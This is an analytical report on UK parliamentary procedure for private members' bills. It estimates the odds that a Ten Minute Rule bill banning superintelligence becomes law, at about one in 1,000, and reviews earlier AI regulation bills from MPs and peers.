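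Major social reforms raise a separate problem. The Institute for Government's *The public must be properly engaged before assisted dying legislation returns* (2026) argues that assisted dying legislation "deserves more than the workings of the private members' bill system". Making private members' bills easier to pass would not meet this criticism, because a far-reaching change in the law would still go through the same limited process. The criticism applies at least as strongly to a ban on superintelligence, which raises technical and security questions that MPs could hardly settle in one Friday sitting.

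The Speaker already has the power to limit speeches and could simply start using it on Fridays. A fixed finishing time for each debate, as government bills have, would go further by guaranteeing a vote. But both changes would mainly help ballot winners in second or third place, and would do little for bills near the bottom of a long list. If each second reading had 90 minutes, MPs could finish three in a day, and a bill in twelfth place would have to wait until the fourth Friday.

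Requiring several MPs to object, instead of one, would make it harder for a lone backbencher to stop a bill, but government whips could easily find a few more MPs to object. Recording objectors' names in Hansard would take up no debating time and would show whether a whip or a backbencher acting alone had blocked a bill. The House could make any of these changes by amending its standing orders, but ministers control most of the time for debating and voting on them. Ministers have little reason to provide that time, because the present rules let them stop bills with very little political damage.

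## Later stages and the consents only ministers can give

Ministers can still stop a private member's bill after it passes its second reading. They control how many of these bills can be in committee at once, and only they can ask the Commons to authorise the spending a bill would cause. If the bill affects the Crown's legal powers, it also needs the King's consent, which a government department normally obtains. The superintelligence bill would probably need both spending authority and the King's consent.

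### One committee at a time

After second reading, a bill goes automatically to a public bill committee, a small group of MPs that examines it clause by clause, unless the House decides that all MPs should examine it together. The Committee of Selection appoints the public bill committee's members. According to the House of Commons Information Office, the sponsor has to supply the names of MPs willing to serve.

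Standing Order No. 84A allows only one public bill committee to work on private members' bills at a time. Other private members' bills have to wait until it finishes, and the Institute for Government points out that it has no deadline. Government bills are not subject to this limit. Only a minister can propose a second committee for private members' bills to sit at the same time.

The limit gives ministers some control over the order in which bills advance. They can propose an extra committee for a bill they like that is waiting behind others, or leave one they dislike in the queue while the remaining Fridays pass.

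In 2013 the Commons Procedure Committee recommended taking this decision away from ministers. The Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills (PMBs)* records that no reform followed. The committee returned to the subject in the 2015–16 session, and its chair, Charles Walker, called the government's reply "a deeply disappointing response".

A bill can avoid the queue if nobody objects. Its sponsor asks for an immediate committee of the whole House, and the bill can then complete its remaining Commons stages the same day. MPs can amend the bill during this process, as they did with the Consumer Arbitration Agreements Bill on 12 February 1988, but they cannot debate the amendments. Because a single objection blocks it, the procedure is of little use to a bill as contentious as Sobel's.

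### The money resolution

A private member's bill cannot have public spending as its main purpose, but it can cause some spending as a side effect. The Hansard Society explains that such a bill needs a money resolution, a separate decision by the Commons to permit the expenditure. Only a minister can move a money resolution, so ministers can hold up a bill by not moving one.

In the 2017–19 session, the Labour MP Afzal Khan introduced the Parliamentary Constituencies (Amendment) Bill to keep 650 seats in the Commons, when the law provided for a cut to 600. The bill won its second reading in December 2017 and went to a committee, but ministers would not move a money resolution, saying they wanted to wait for the bodies reviewing constituency boundaries to report. The committee met repeatedly and adjourned each time without working through the clauses, and the bill fell at the end of the session.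 In 2020 Parliament passed a government bill that kept the 650 seats.

The main argument for giving ministers this power is that they have to raise the money and answer for the public finances. That would justify refusing a resolution for a bill the country cannot afford. But ministers can also refuse one because they dislike the policy, and in Khan's case they did so after the House had voted for the bill in principle.

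ControlAI's draft of the superintelligence bill would cost public money in several ways. The May 2026 version requires the Home Secretary to keep a register of major suppliers of computing power for AI and review it every year. The Home Secretary would also have to convene or co-convene an international meeting of ministers in each half of the year, and test emergency plans at least every six months. Inspectors could enter company premises and test AI systems, which would mean paying people with the skills to do so.

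No official source has ruled on whether the draft needs a money resolution. Judging by its clauses, it almost certainly does, because these new duties would cost the government money. The House's clerks would have to settle the point based on whatever text Sobel printed.

Sobel could try to avoid needing spending authority by removing the most expensive provisions, but that would leave a criminal ban without the register and inspections meant to reveal whether anyone was breaking it. Even then, the clerks could decide that investigating and prosecuting the new offences needed spending authority.

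If he kept the provisions, he would be asking ministers to authorise spending on a bill they had already declined to support. Khan could not get ministers to authorise spending even after winning a second reading.

### Report and third reading

Once the committee has finished, the bill returns to the whole House for its report stage, normally on one of the last six Fridays. MPs debate only amendments, which they can table up to three days beforehand. The Speaker chooses which ones the House will discuss.

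The sponsor has some advantages in the selection and order of amendments. The Cabinet Office's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025), a manual for officials who work on bills, still recommends the criteria that Speaker Horace King set out in 1967, under which the Speaker selects every amendment from the MP in charge of a private member's bill. The sponsor's amendments also come before the government's, whereas on a government bill ministers' new clauses come first.

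Opponents can prolong the debate with their own amendments. Supporters may need to move a closure to get a decision on an amendment, and each closure requires 100 votes, as at second reading. The House of Commons Information Office advises sponsors to do "a fair amount of unofficial whipping in advance". An MP who persuaded 100 colleagues to stay in London for the second reading may need them again months later, perhaps for more than one closure vote in a day.

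The third reading can follow on the same day, but MPs cannot change the text at that stage.

### King's Consent

Some bills need the monarch's consent before either House can pass them. This is separate from Royal Assent, which comes later. The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel's *King's and Prince's Consent* (2022), a guide for the government lawyers who draft bills, says that the requirement applies to bills affecting the Crown's property, its personal interests or the royal prerogative. The prerogative is the set of powers that the Crown holds under common law rather than under an Act of Parliament. Ministers now exercise many of these powers, including those to make treaties and wage war.

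The authorities in the two Houses decide whether a bill needs consent, after hearing from the government's lawyers. If it does, the relevant department writes to the Palace, which expects at least 14 days' notice. A member of the Privy Council, the monarch's formal body of advisers, then signals consent at third reading in each House. In the Commons, the Privy Counsellor is almost always a serving minister, who nods when the Chair asks.

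Without that signal, the House cannot vote on the third reading. A Commons committee report quotes the same rule from *Erskine May*, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure. The report also quotes Professor Robert Blackburn of King's College London, who explains that consent allows Parliament to consider a bill and does not mean that the monarch supports it.

ControlAI's draft would impose its ban on the Crown, which includes government departments. This does not by itself mean the bill would need consent, because *Handling a Bill in Parliament*, the government's guidance for drafters, says that a bill can apply to the Crown without it. The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel adds that a bill does not need consent merely because it affects Crown servants such as ministers or the armed forces.

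Two other features of the draft give stronger grounds for requiring it. The first is the duty to seek an international agreement banning superintelligence. Making treaties is a prerogative power, and the draft would require ministers to use it for a particular purpose and lists what the agreement should contain.

The second is the effect on the armed forces. Parliament needed consent for its bans on chemical weapons in 1996, landmines in 1998 and cluster munitions in 2010, because each ban limited the methods of waging war. A superintelligence ban that bound the Crown would arguably do the same, by stopping the forces from developing or using such a system as a weapon. The bill for the Cultural Property (Armed Conflicts) Act 2017 did not need consent, but it prohibited only conduct that was already unlawful for British forces.

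Sobel's bill would probably need consent if he kept the treaty duty and the ban on Crown use, because the guidance cites *Erskine May* for the practice of requiring consent in doubtful cases. The guidance exempts remote effects on the prerogative, and the draft's effect is arguably remote because ministers would have to seek a treaty but would still conduct the negotiations and decide whether to sign the result. No official source has ruled on this either.

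A lack of consent has stopped private members' bills before. The Independent counted at least three cases since 1990. One was Labour MP Tam Dalyell's 1999 bill to transfer the power to authorise military strikes on Iraq from the Queen to Parliament.

The government later told a Commons committee that it would generally seek consent for a private member's bill if asked, even if it opposed the bill. It made exceptions for bills with no real prospect of progress and for those submitted too late. A bill about to have its third reading would be hard to describe as having no prospects, so King's Consent is probably a smaller obstacle for Sobel than the money resolution, and he would face it later. If he reintroduced the bill in another session, the government would have to approach the Palace again, even if the text was identical.

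### The Lords and the last Friday

After its third reading in the Commons, a private member's bill needs a peer to take it through the Lords. Luciana Berger, who leads ControlAI's campaign among UK lawmakers, would be an obvious choice for Sobel's bill. The Cabinet Office says the Lords will almost always give a second reading to a bill that the Commons has passed. Peers may still amend it heavily or reject it afterwards.

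The second reading is on a sitting Friday, and the Lords normally take bills in the order members introduced them. All later stages happen in the main chamber, with minimum gaps between them. For example, the Lords' procedural guide on UK Parliament's website requires three clear sitting days between the end of report stage and third reading.

A bill moves much faster if nobody tables an amendment. The Lords can then skip the committee and report stages, and the third reading is usually unopposed. These formal steps can also happen on a day other than a Friday, by agreement. The sponsor therefore has a strong reason to settle disagreements before the bill leaves the Commons.

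The main danger is running out of time. If peers amend the bill, the Commons must consider their amendments on a private members' bill Friday. The Cabinet Office warns that after the last of those Fridays, any Lords amendment is "fatal" because MPs have no opportunity to consider it. This applies even to an amendment that corrects a small mistake.

If a bill reaches the Lords two weeks before the final Commons Friday, peers have time for little more than a second reading before that date. If they later notice that a clause refers to the wrong section, they must either pass the bill with the mistake or correct it and lose the whole bill. An opponent could therefore stop the bill by winning a vote on one modest amendment, without persuading the Lords to reject it.

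Private member's bills that reach the Lords do not usually fall there, partly because few arrive without ministers' support. The Institute for Government found that only 15 fell in the second House after securing a second reading between 2010 and 2024. Contentious bills are more likely to fall. Kim Leadbeater's assisted dying bill, for example, ran out of time in the Lords.

The devolved governments could also affect the timetable. ControlAI's draft covers the whole UK and creates criminal offences, and *Handling a Bill in Parliament* says the Scottish Government is responsible for scrutinising new offences under Scots law. If the bill dealt with devolved matters, ministers would normally want a legislative consent motion, in which a devolved parliament agrees to Westminster legislating on them. The Cabinet Office tells departments to find out before report stage in the first House whether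 they are likely to get one, since changes made in the second House may leave too little time. No official source has said whether Sobel's bill would need such a motion.

### What changes when ministers support a bill

Ministers have to agree a collective position on each private member's bill before its second reading. The responsible minister writes to the Parliamentary Business and Legislation Committee, the Cabinet committee that manages the government's legislative programme. A minister who wants to oppose the bill has to explain why, but does not need the committee's clearance. A minister who wants to support it needs clearance from both that committee and the Cabinet committee responsible for the policy.

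It also takes more preparation, because the department has to assess the bill's legal issues, its effects on the devolved governments and any powers it gives ministers. The department may also have to estimate the costs and benefits. The Cabinet Office asks for the letter seeking clearance at least a month before second reading. For Sobel's original date of 13 November, the letter was due by about 13 October, only five weeks after his speech.

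Under the guidance, the government cannot normally oppose a bill just because it is badly drafted. If that is the only problem, ministers should support the bill and fix it in committee. They should also consider whether they could accept an amended version of a bill they otherwise dislike. A sponsor who has not yet published a text can leave out the disputed parts from the start.

The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel can help draft a bill once ministers support it. Otherwise, backbenchers get little official help. The ten MPs placed highest in the ballot could claim up to £200 each for drafting, a sum the Commons set in 1971 and had not raised by 2010. Ten Minute Rule sponsors could not claim this money. They often rely on campaign groups, as Sobel did.

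ControlAI's draft would benefit from a professional drafter. In the May version, clause 20 sets the fine for companies that fail to take required precautions, but it cites subsection 13(7), on the Home Secretary's duty to review an assessment, instead of subsection 13(9), which contains the offence. Clause 34 cites clause 36 for the definition of "reporting period", which is in clause 35. ControlAI may have corrected these mistakes before it released the text in September. A Commons committee could easily fix such mistakes, but they could stop the bill from passing if peers found them after the last Friday.

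Government support also removes most procedural obstacles. Whips have no reason to object to the bill after 2.30pm and can help find 100 MPs for a closure. A minister can move the money resolution and propose a second committee if other bills are occupying the only one. When the bill reaches the Lords, the minister can suggest a peer to sponsor it and tell officials to help, much as they would with a government bill.

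If there is still too little time on Fridays, ministers can occasionally find time for the bill on another day, when it must appear on the agenda as government business.

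## How often these bills become law

Between 2010 and 2024, MPs introduced 806 Ten Minute Rule bills, of which five (0.6 per cent) became law. Both totals are sums of the session figures in the Hansard Society's guide to private members' bills. Across all types of private member's bill, the Institute for Government counts 2,516 introduced in the same period and 110 passed. Three-quarters of those that passed came from the ballot.

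### Success rates by type of bill

The House of Commons Information Office published similar figures for the 27 sessions from 1983–84 to 2009–10. The table compares them with the Hansard Society's.

| Type of bill | Passed, 1983–84 to 2009–10 | Rate | Passed, 2010–12 to 2023–24 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot | 186 of 537 | 34.6% | 83 of 220 | 37.7% |
| Presentation | 41 of 773 | 5.3% | 17 of 971 | 1.8% |
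| Ten Minute Rule | 12 of 1,328 | 0.9% | 5 of 806 | 0.6% |
| Lords | 56 of 186 | 30.1% | 5 of 523 | 1.0% |
| All | 295 of 2,824 | 10.4% | 110 of 2,520 | 4.4% |

In the later period a ballot bill was about 60 times as likely to become law as a Ten Minute Rule bill. Ballot bills' priority on Fridays explains part of this gap, but the sponsors also tend to have different aims. Some ballot winners take a handout bill that ministers already support. Many Ten Minute Rule sponsors only want to make the speech, and their bills count as failures even if they never wrote a clause. If half of the 806 sponsors had no intention of changing the law, the rate for the others would still be only 1.2 per cent.

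Presentation bills make a fairer comparison because they have the same low priority for debate on Fridays. They were more successful than Ten Minute Rule bills in both periods. In 2022–23, seven of 147 presentation bills passed, compared with none of the 86 Ten Minute Rule bills. The difference is probably due to the bills' content, since MPs often use presentation bills for small changes that nobody opposes.

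The success rate of Lords bills appears to fall sharply mostly because the two sources count different bills. The Information Office seems to include only Lords bills that reached the Commons, whereas the Hansard Society includes every private member's bill that a peer introduced.

### The longer record

Ten Minute Rule bills used to become law more often. The session totals in *The Success of Private Members' Bills* (House of Commons Information Office, 2010) add up to 66 Ten Minute Rule Acts between 1948–49 and 2009–10, 52 of them passed by the end of the 1972–73 session. Some were major reforms. Roy Jenkins used the procedure for his Obscene Publications Bill in 1958–59, and Leo Abse used it for the 1967 Act that decriminalised sex between men in England and Wales.

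The factsheet does not give the number of Ten Minute Rule bills introduced in those years, so there is no comparable success rate. A ministerial answer in Hansard gives the number of all private members' bills introduced and passed in each session from 1957–58 to 1986–87. The share that became law was 53 per cent (24 of 45) in the first of those sessions and 18 per cent (15 of 85) in the last.

The rate has since fallen to about 4 per cent, mainly because MPs and peers introduce so many more bills. The number of Acts has also fallen, but by much less. An average session between 2010 and 2024 produced ten Acts from about 230 bills. Longer sessions explain only some of the increase in bills. According to the Institute for Government, MPs introduced 0.6 private members' bills per sitting day in 1997–98 and 1.7 in 2023–24.

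Ten Minute Rule successes also come in clusters. From 2002–03 to 2013–14, MPs introduced 632 of these bills, and none became law. All five recent successes were among the 298 bills introduced in the next four sessions. MPs introduced another 254 between 2019 and 2024, and none of those became law.

### Why published counts differ

Published success rates differ, partly because some writers leave out bills introduced in the Lords. For the 2019–21 session, The House magazine counts 192 bills and the Hansard Society counts 278, because only the Hansard Society includes bills introduced by peers. Both count seven Acts, so the success rate is 3.6 per cent on the first count and 2.5 per cent on the second.

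Definitions have also changed. The ministerial answer in Hansard includes bills about individual charities, such as one for the Royal Institution, but the Information Office's factsheet leaves them out. This helps explain why Hansard gives 24 Acts for 1957–58 and the factsheet gives 21.

Sources sometimes differ on how an MP introduced a bill. UKPOL's *Successful Private Members Bills Between 1983 and 2024* (2024), a copy of a list compiled by the House of Commons, has 17 ballot Acts and six presentation Acts for 2022–23, while the Hansard Society has 16 and seven. The Information Office's summary table gives eight Ten Minute Rule Acts for the 1957–58 session, but its list of titles has seven.

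The House magazine's best-known figures have the wrong starting date. The magazine reports that MPs had introduced 883 Ten Minute Rule bills and 925 presentation bills "since the start of the 1988 session", and that only 16 had become law. But the Information Office counts 1,076 Ten Minute Rule bills between 1988–89 and 2009–10 alone.

A start in 2006–07 fits much better. From then to 2021–22, the session figures give 862 Ten Minute Rule bills and exactly 16 Acts from the two routes combined, five of which began as Ten Minute Rule bills. The other 21 bills in the magazine's total could have come from the early months of the following session. On that reading, the magazine's success rate for Ten Minute Rule bills is five in 883, again about 0.6 per cent.

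### The last session and the current one

The 2024–26 session does not appear to have changed the pattern. In a written answer of 6 January 2026, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, the Leader of the House of Lords named four private members' bills from the Commons that had become law. They dealt with:

- imports of dogs, cats and ferrets
- attacks by dogs on livestock
- absent voting in Scotland and Wales
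- insurance-style indemnities for spaceflight operators

UK Parliament records Royal Assent for a fifth on 22 January, and others may have followed before the session closed.

At least three of the four named Acts did not begin under the Ten Minute Rule. UK Parliament's *Private Members' Bill (Ballot Bill)* lists the Acts on pet imports and absent voting, and Parliament's separate list of Ten Minute Rule bills does not include the livestock Act. The fifth bill had its first reading on 16 October 2024, the day the ballot winners presented their bills, so it probably came from the ballot too. The answer does not include the origin of the spaceflight bill.

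The number of Ten Minute Rule bills MPs introduced in the 2024–26 session is harder to establish. UK Parliament's list contained 1,057 in February 2026 but gave no start date. If it starts in 2006–07, as the magazine's count seems to, subtracting the known totals for earlier sessions leaves about 77. On that estimate, at most one of the 77 or so had become law by late January, and quite possibly none had. This is too uncertain to include in the main rate.

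Most private members' bills in that session stalled early. By about the start of November 2025, more than 15 months after the session opened, 211 of the 247 bills across both Houses had not passed their second reading and only one had become law, according to Parallel Parliament's *Private Members' Bills (PMBs) currently before Parliament*. Even bills with a ballot place often stalled, and 13 of them were still at the initial stages in January 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ballot Bills (PMBs) currently before Parliament*.

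The current session began too recently to calculate a success rate. In the 2024–26 session, four of the first five Acts came in the three months after that November snapshot, so a count taken partway through a session understates the final success rate.

### How the odds change by stage

MPs and peers introduced 2,516 private members' bills of all types between 2010 and 2024, and 110 of them, about 4 per cent, became law. The Institute for Government found that 698 of the bills had a second reading debate scheduled in their first House. The number of Acts is about one-sixth of that figure.

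More than half of the bills that passed second reading and secured a committee date in their first House became law. Only 110 bills became law in total, so fewer than about 220 must have reached that stage, or less than 9 per cent of those introduced.

The Institute for Government counts 698 scheduled debates, but there were 806 Ten Minute Rule bills in the period, and every sponsor names a Friday. The Institute must therefore be using a stricter test than whether a bill has a date. Sobel's bill had a date of 13 November, but it was in twelfth place and might not meet that test, so the date alone does not raise its chance of becoming law to one in six.

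The better-than-even odds at committee stage would not apply straightforwardly to Sobel's bill either. Most bills that reach a committee come from the ballot and have already got through a Friday debate, often because ministers are content with them. If Sobel's bill reached committee, that would be encouraging mainly because it would suggest that ministers had stopped opposing it.

### The five Ten Minute Rule Acts since 2010

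UKPOL's list names the five successes and their sponsors:

- The Specialist Printing Equipment and Materials (Offences) Act 2015, sponsored by David Amess, made it an offence to supply specialist printing equipment for use in crime, such as making false documents.
- The Driving Instructors (Registration) Act 2016, also sponsored by Amess, changed the rules for instructors leaving and rejoining the official register.
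- The House of Commons Members' Fund Act 2016, sponsored by Paul Beresford, updated the law on a fund that helps former MPs and their families.
- The Guardianship (Missing Persons) Act 2017, sponsored by Kevin Hollinrake, allowed courts in England and Wales to appoint someone to manage a missing person's property and money.
- The Holocaust (Return of Cultural Objects) (Amendment) Act 2019, sponsored by Theresa Villiers, kept in force a power for national museums to return objects lost in the Nazi era.

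Each of these Acts dealt with a narrow problem. The guardianship Act was the most ambitious, since it created a new legal role, but it relied on existing courts and a public body that already existed to supervise the guardians. None of the five created a new regulator or restricted an entire industry. Villiers's Act rested on a principle that Parliament had already accepted in a 2009 Act.

The 2009 Act began as a presentation bill from Andrew Dismore, then a Labour MP. He told The House magazine that a private member's bill has to do some good, be "pretty short, and not cost anything". The five Acts broadly fit this advice, although the guardianship Act was not especially short. One of them created a criminal offence aimed at people who help forgers, so a bill that creates an offence can pass, at least in a case like that.

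All five sponsors were Conservatives, and their party was in government at the time, alone or in coalition. The party held roughly half the seats in the Commons and so had roughly half the slots. If party made no difference, the chance of all five successes coming from its MPs was about one in 32. This suggests that sitting on the government side helps, though five cases are too few to prove it. Sobel, a Labour MP under a Labour government, has the same advantage, but so did the sponsors of hundreds of Conservative bills that failed.

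The list does not include ministers' views on each bill, but they must at least have been willing to let all five through, since a whip could have objected.

### Whether government support decides the outcome

Even a bill with government support can fail if Parliament has too little time for it. General elections shortened the sessions of 2000–01 and 2004–05, leaving fewer Fridays for private members' bills, and none of the 118 introduced in those sessions became law. Forty of them came from the ballot, and some of these were very probably handout bills, which ministers support.

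A bill can also pass against ministers' wishes, as the two Brexit Acts did in 2019, but only if a majority of MPs takes control of the timetable. Those two are the only clear cases of this among the 110 Acts of 2010–24, though there may be others, since nobody has published a list of the government's position on each bill.

A bill can become law even if its sponsor does not belong to the governing party. In UKPOL's list for 2022–23, Labour, Liberal Democrat or Scottish National Party MPs sponsored seven of the 17 Acts that began as ballot bills. These seven covered subjects on which a Conservative government could agree with its opponents, such as carers' leave and the trade in shark fins.

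It is harder to tell how much government support itself helps a bill become law. Ministers tend to back bills that are cheap, narrow and popular, which would meet fewer objections anyway. A high success rate among supported bills would therefore partly reflect which bills ministers choose.

The upskirting bill that Chope blocked in 2018 had support from almost every side, but the proposal became law only after ministers gave it government time. Wera Hobhouse, the Liberal Democrat MP who introduced the bill, told The House magazine that private members' bills depend on "the good will of government".

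Support from ministers improves a bill's chances, though nobody has measured by how much. A Ten Minute Rule bill that ministers oppose has almost no chance of becoming law.

### An estimate for the Sobel bill

Of the 806 Ten Minute Rule bills in 2010–24, five (0.6 per cent) became law. Adding the 27 earlier sessions brings the total to 17 of 2,134 (0.8 per cent). Both rates include bills that ministers supported as well as ones they opposed, so the chances of Sobel's bill should be lower.

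Four features of his bill count against it:

- Length: ControlAI's draft has at least 35 clauses, so MPs would have far more to examine than in a typical successful bill.
- Criminal penalties: the 2015 printing Act shows that these do not rule a bill out, but Sobel's would apply to companies doing research that is now legal.
- Cost: the draft would almost certainly need a money resolution.
- Government refusal: ministers have already declined to support it.

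It is better to estimate how likely ministers are to change their minds, and then how likely the bill would be to pass if they did, than to cut the estimate separately for each of these four factors. A long, expensive and contentious bill is the kind that ministers refuse, so their refusal already reflects much of the effect of its length, expense and contentiousness.

The record allows a rough estimate of the second part, the chance that a bill ministers are willing to accept becomes law. Five of the 806 bills from 2010–24 passed. If ministers were willing to accept 50 of the 806, which is a guess, an accepted bill had about a one in ten chance of passing. If they were willing to accept only 20, the chance was one in four.

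The first part is a political judgement. Nothing in the bill's progress since the speech has forced the government to reconsider. If the chance that ministers accept some version of the bill this session is one in 100, the overall chance is one in 100 times one in ten, or one in 1,000.

More generous assumptions do not change the estimate much. If there is a one in 20 chance that ministers change their minds, the bill's chance of becoming law is one in 200. Also using the higher passing rate of one in four gives one in 80, or 1.25 per cent. This is above the base rate for all Ten Minute Rule bills, which is hard to justify for a bill that ministers have publicly refused to support.

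The bill has too few supporters for a repeat of the 2019 votes to add anything much to the estimate.

A reasonable estimate of the bill's chance of becoming law this session is therefore about one in 1,000, and the chance is very probably less than one in 200. That includes any version of the bill, even one that ministers had cut down to a reporting duty. The chance that the ban becomes law as ControlAI drafted it is lower still. Reintroducing the bill in later sessions would give it more chances, but each would be just as poor unless ministers changed their position.

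Five successes are too few to support firm conclusions. If every bill had the same independent chance of passing, five in 806 would be consistent with a true rate between about 0.2 and 1.4 per cent. The uncertainty is greater than this range suggests because the successes came close together and one MP was responsible for two of them. A count starting in 2019 would include no successes.

The record is even less informative about bills that ministers oppose. If they opposed about 750 of the 806 and none of those passed, the true rate for such bills could still be as high as 0.4 per cent. The estimate of one in 1,000 therefore depends on how the procedure works and on a judgement about ministers, as well as on the count. A new list showing which Ten Minute Rule bills ministers had accepted could easily raise or lower the estimate several-fold. The bill would be a realistic prospect only if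 the estimate were too low by a factor of 100 or more.

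## Earlier AI bills from backbenchers and peers

Between 2021 and 2025, one MP and three peers introduced at least six private members' bills on AI or automated decisions. None became law. Most were still waiting for their next stage when the parliamentary session ended, and none appears to have lost a vote. The Labour MP Chi Onwurah introduced another on 9 September 2026, the day after Sobel's speech. The table may not include every such bill.

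| Sponsor and bill | Route | Introduced | Aim | Furthest stage | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lord Clement-Jones, Public Authority Algorithm Bill | Lords | November 2021 | Make public bodies assess automated decision systems | Lords first reading | Session ended |
| Mick Whitley, Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Workers' Rights) Bill | Ten Minute Rule | 17 May 2023 | Protect workers whose employers use AI | Commons first reading | Session ended before its second reading date |
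| Lord Holmes, Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill | Lords | 22 November 2023 | Create an AI Authority and duties for businesses | Passed the Lords, 10 May 2024 | General election |
| Lord Clement-Jones, Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill | Lords | 9 September 2024 | Make public bodies assess and disclose automated systems | Passed the Lords, 7 February 2025; Commons first reading | No Commons debate before the session ended |
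| Baroness Owen, bill on sexually explicit deepfakes | Lords | 2024 | Make creating the images an offence | Before the Lords on 7 February 2025 | Government put a similar offence in its own bill |
| Lord Holmes, Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill | Lords | 4 March 2025 | Revive his earlier bill | Lords first reading | Session ended |
| Chi Onwurah, Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill | Ten Minute Rule | 9 September 2026 | Require consent for models of a person's preferences | Commons first reading | Second reading listed for 13 November 2026; outcome unconfirmed |

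The six failures do not show that AI bills do worse than others. Only about 1 per cent of Lords bills and Ten Minute Rule bills became law between 2010 and 2024, and at that rate six bills on any subject would all fail about 94 per cent of the time. The debates are more useful than the number of failures, because ministers and other critics explained what they disliked about each proposal.

### Workers' rights and digital twins

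Mick Whitley, then the Labour MP for Birkenhead, based his bill on a manifesto from the TUC, the federation of British trade unions. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Workers’ Rights)* (2023), employers would have had to consult staff and unions before introducing AI at work. Workers would have had the right to have a person review any high-risk decision made by AI. The bill would also have reversed the burden of proof in discrimination claims over such decisions. Whitley cited an Amazon recruitment tool, trained on the company's mostly male hires, that marked down applications from women.

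Whitley told MPs that he had not managed to print the bill in time and was "realistic about its chances". He hoped to start a conversation. Nobody opposed the motion, but all 11 MPs who joined him in presenting the bill were Labour, and Labour was in opposition. Whitley named 24 November 2023 for second reading, but the session ended in October, so the reading could not take place. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Workers' Rights) Bill* (2023) shows no progress after first reading.

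As chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Onwurah has a more prominent position than Whitley had. In July 2025 the committee called for a right to reset the algorithms that choose what people see online. Ministers did not provide one, and Onwurah then proposed to go further. *Dame Chi Onwurah MP brings to Parliament a ground-breaking bill to protect* (Onwurah, 2026) says the bill would outlaw digital twins of people who have not given express permission.

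Her definition of a digital twin covers any algorithm or model that includes a person's preferences, which is broader than the copy of a face or voice that the term suggests. A music service that recommends songs based on a customer's listening history would arguably need permission, and so would a supermarket that tailors offers to past purchases. This breadth makes it hard for companies to avoid the law by changing their methods, but it also brings in many businesses that do not impersonate their customers.

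Chairing a select committee gives an MP no extra time for a bill. Howse (2026) reported in *Tech giants need ban on creating AI-powered 'digital twins,' UK lawmaker says* that Onwurah's bill was unlikely to pass without government support. UK Parliament's *Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill* (2026) lists the bill's second reading for 13 November, the same Friday as Sobel's. She named the date a day after he did, so her bill would normally have been placed below his, which was twelfth.

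### Lord Holmes's AI Authority

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced the broadest of these bills in November 2023, while his party was in government. Earlier that year, ministers had published a White Paper, a statement of policy, in which they asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI. They proposed neither a new regulator nor, at first, any new law. Brown (2023), in *Private Members’ Bill on Artificial Intelligence Introduced in House of Lords*, saw the bill as a response to gaps in that plan, since existing regulators might lack the time or technical skills for AI, and some uses of it might fall outside every regulator's remit.

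Lord Holmes's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* had only nine clauses. Its main proposal was an AI Authority that would coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps in their responsibilities. The Authority would also review existing law and accredit independent auditors of AI systems. Holmes gave the example of a job applicant whom an AI system had wrongly left off a shortlist and who had nowhere to complain.

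The bill would have put the White Paper's five principles into law:

- safety, security and robustness
- transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a decision and have it put right

The bill added other principles, including that businesses should test AI thoroughly and that any burden on businesses should be proportionate to the benefits. The Authority would have had to "have regard to" all of these principles, which is a weaker duty than having to achieve them.

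Regulators would also have had to set up "sandboxes", in which firms test new products on real customers on a small scale, with safeguards. Britain had used one for financial technology since 2016, and Holmes said more than 50 jurisdictions had copied it.

The duties on businesses were more demanding. Any business that developed, deployed or used AI would have needed an AI officer responsible for its safe, ethical and unbiased use. Anyone involved in training AI would have had to give the Authority a record of all the third-party data and intellectual property they used, and assure it that they had informed consent.

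Critics said the bill covered too much, mainly because of these duties. Taken literally, the bill would have required a café that used a chatbot to answer customers' emails to have an AI officer, and a student who trained a small model for coursework to send the Authority a record of the data. Holmes told peers he had drawn the definition of AI "deliberately broadly", according to Parallel Parliament's *All 4 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 22nd Mar 2024* (2024).

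The minister, Viscount Camrose, argued that compulsory AI officers could quickly become a burden out of proportion to the risk of most uses. In his reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2024), he also warned that laws made too early could be ineffective or soon out of date. He did not rule out legislation, and expected regulators to eventually need a legal duty to consider the five principles.

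Some Conservative backbenchers had similar doubts. Baroness Stowell opposed the Authority and feared that extensive rules would protect the largest technology companies from competition. Lord Vaizey thought AI could develop largely under self-regulation, as the internet's technical standards had. Baroness Moyo supported the bill but worried that the Authority would treat innovation as a secondary aim.

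Holmes answered that the AI officer was a role that need not be full-time in a start-up, and that the principle of proportionality would prevent excessive demands. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, defended the bill's breadth. He said that courts in the 19th century had sometimes made the mistake of making separate rules for separate markets, and that a simple law for the whole economy would avoid repeating it. Baroness Kidron added that legislating sector by sector would take an enormous amount of parliamentary effort.

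Kidron and Thomas had a good case for a general law, but Holmes's reliance on proportionality was less convincing. His bill required the AI Authority to consider proportionality, but a minister would have written the rules on AI officers, and those rules had to apply to "any business" that used AI. The minister could have kept the duties light for a café that used AI but could not have exempted it. Limiting the clause to higher-risk uses would have dealt with much of the criticism.

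### Why passing the Lords was not enough

Nobody made that change. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* records that on 24 April 2024 the Lords discharged the order sending the bill to committee. This is the usual step when no peer has tabled an amendment. Peers passed the bill on 10 May and sent it to the Commons, although Camrose repeated that the government did not support it. Parallel Parliament's *Third Reading* (2024) records no vote.

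The bill's passage shows that many peers sympathised with its aims, but peers seldom obstruct private members' bills, so it does not show that they had settled the details or that ministers had changed their minds. Lord Empey, an Ulster Unionist, had said at second reading that the bill would become law only if the government took it over. Parliament closed for the general election later in May, before MPs could debate the bill.

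The bill fell because of the election, but it might have failed even with more time, because it would still have had to wait for a Friday debate in the Commons. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had much more time for his second bill on automated decisions. It passed the Lords on 7 February 2025 and had its first reading in the Commons. More than a year later, UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill* still showed no Commons second reading.

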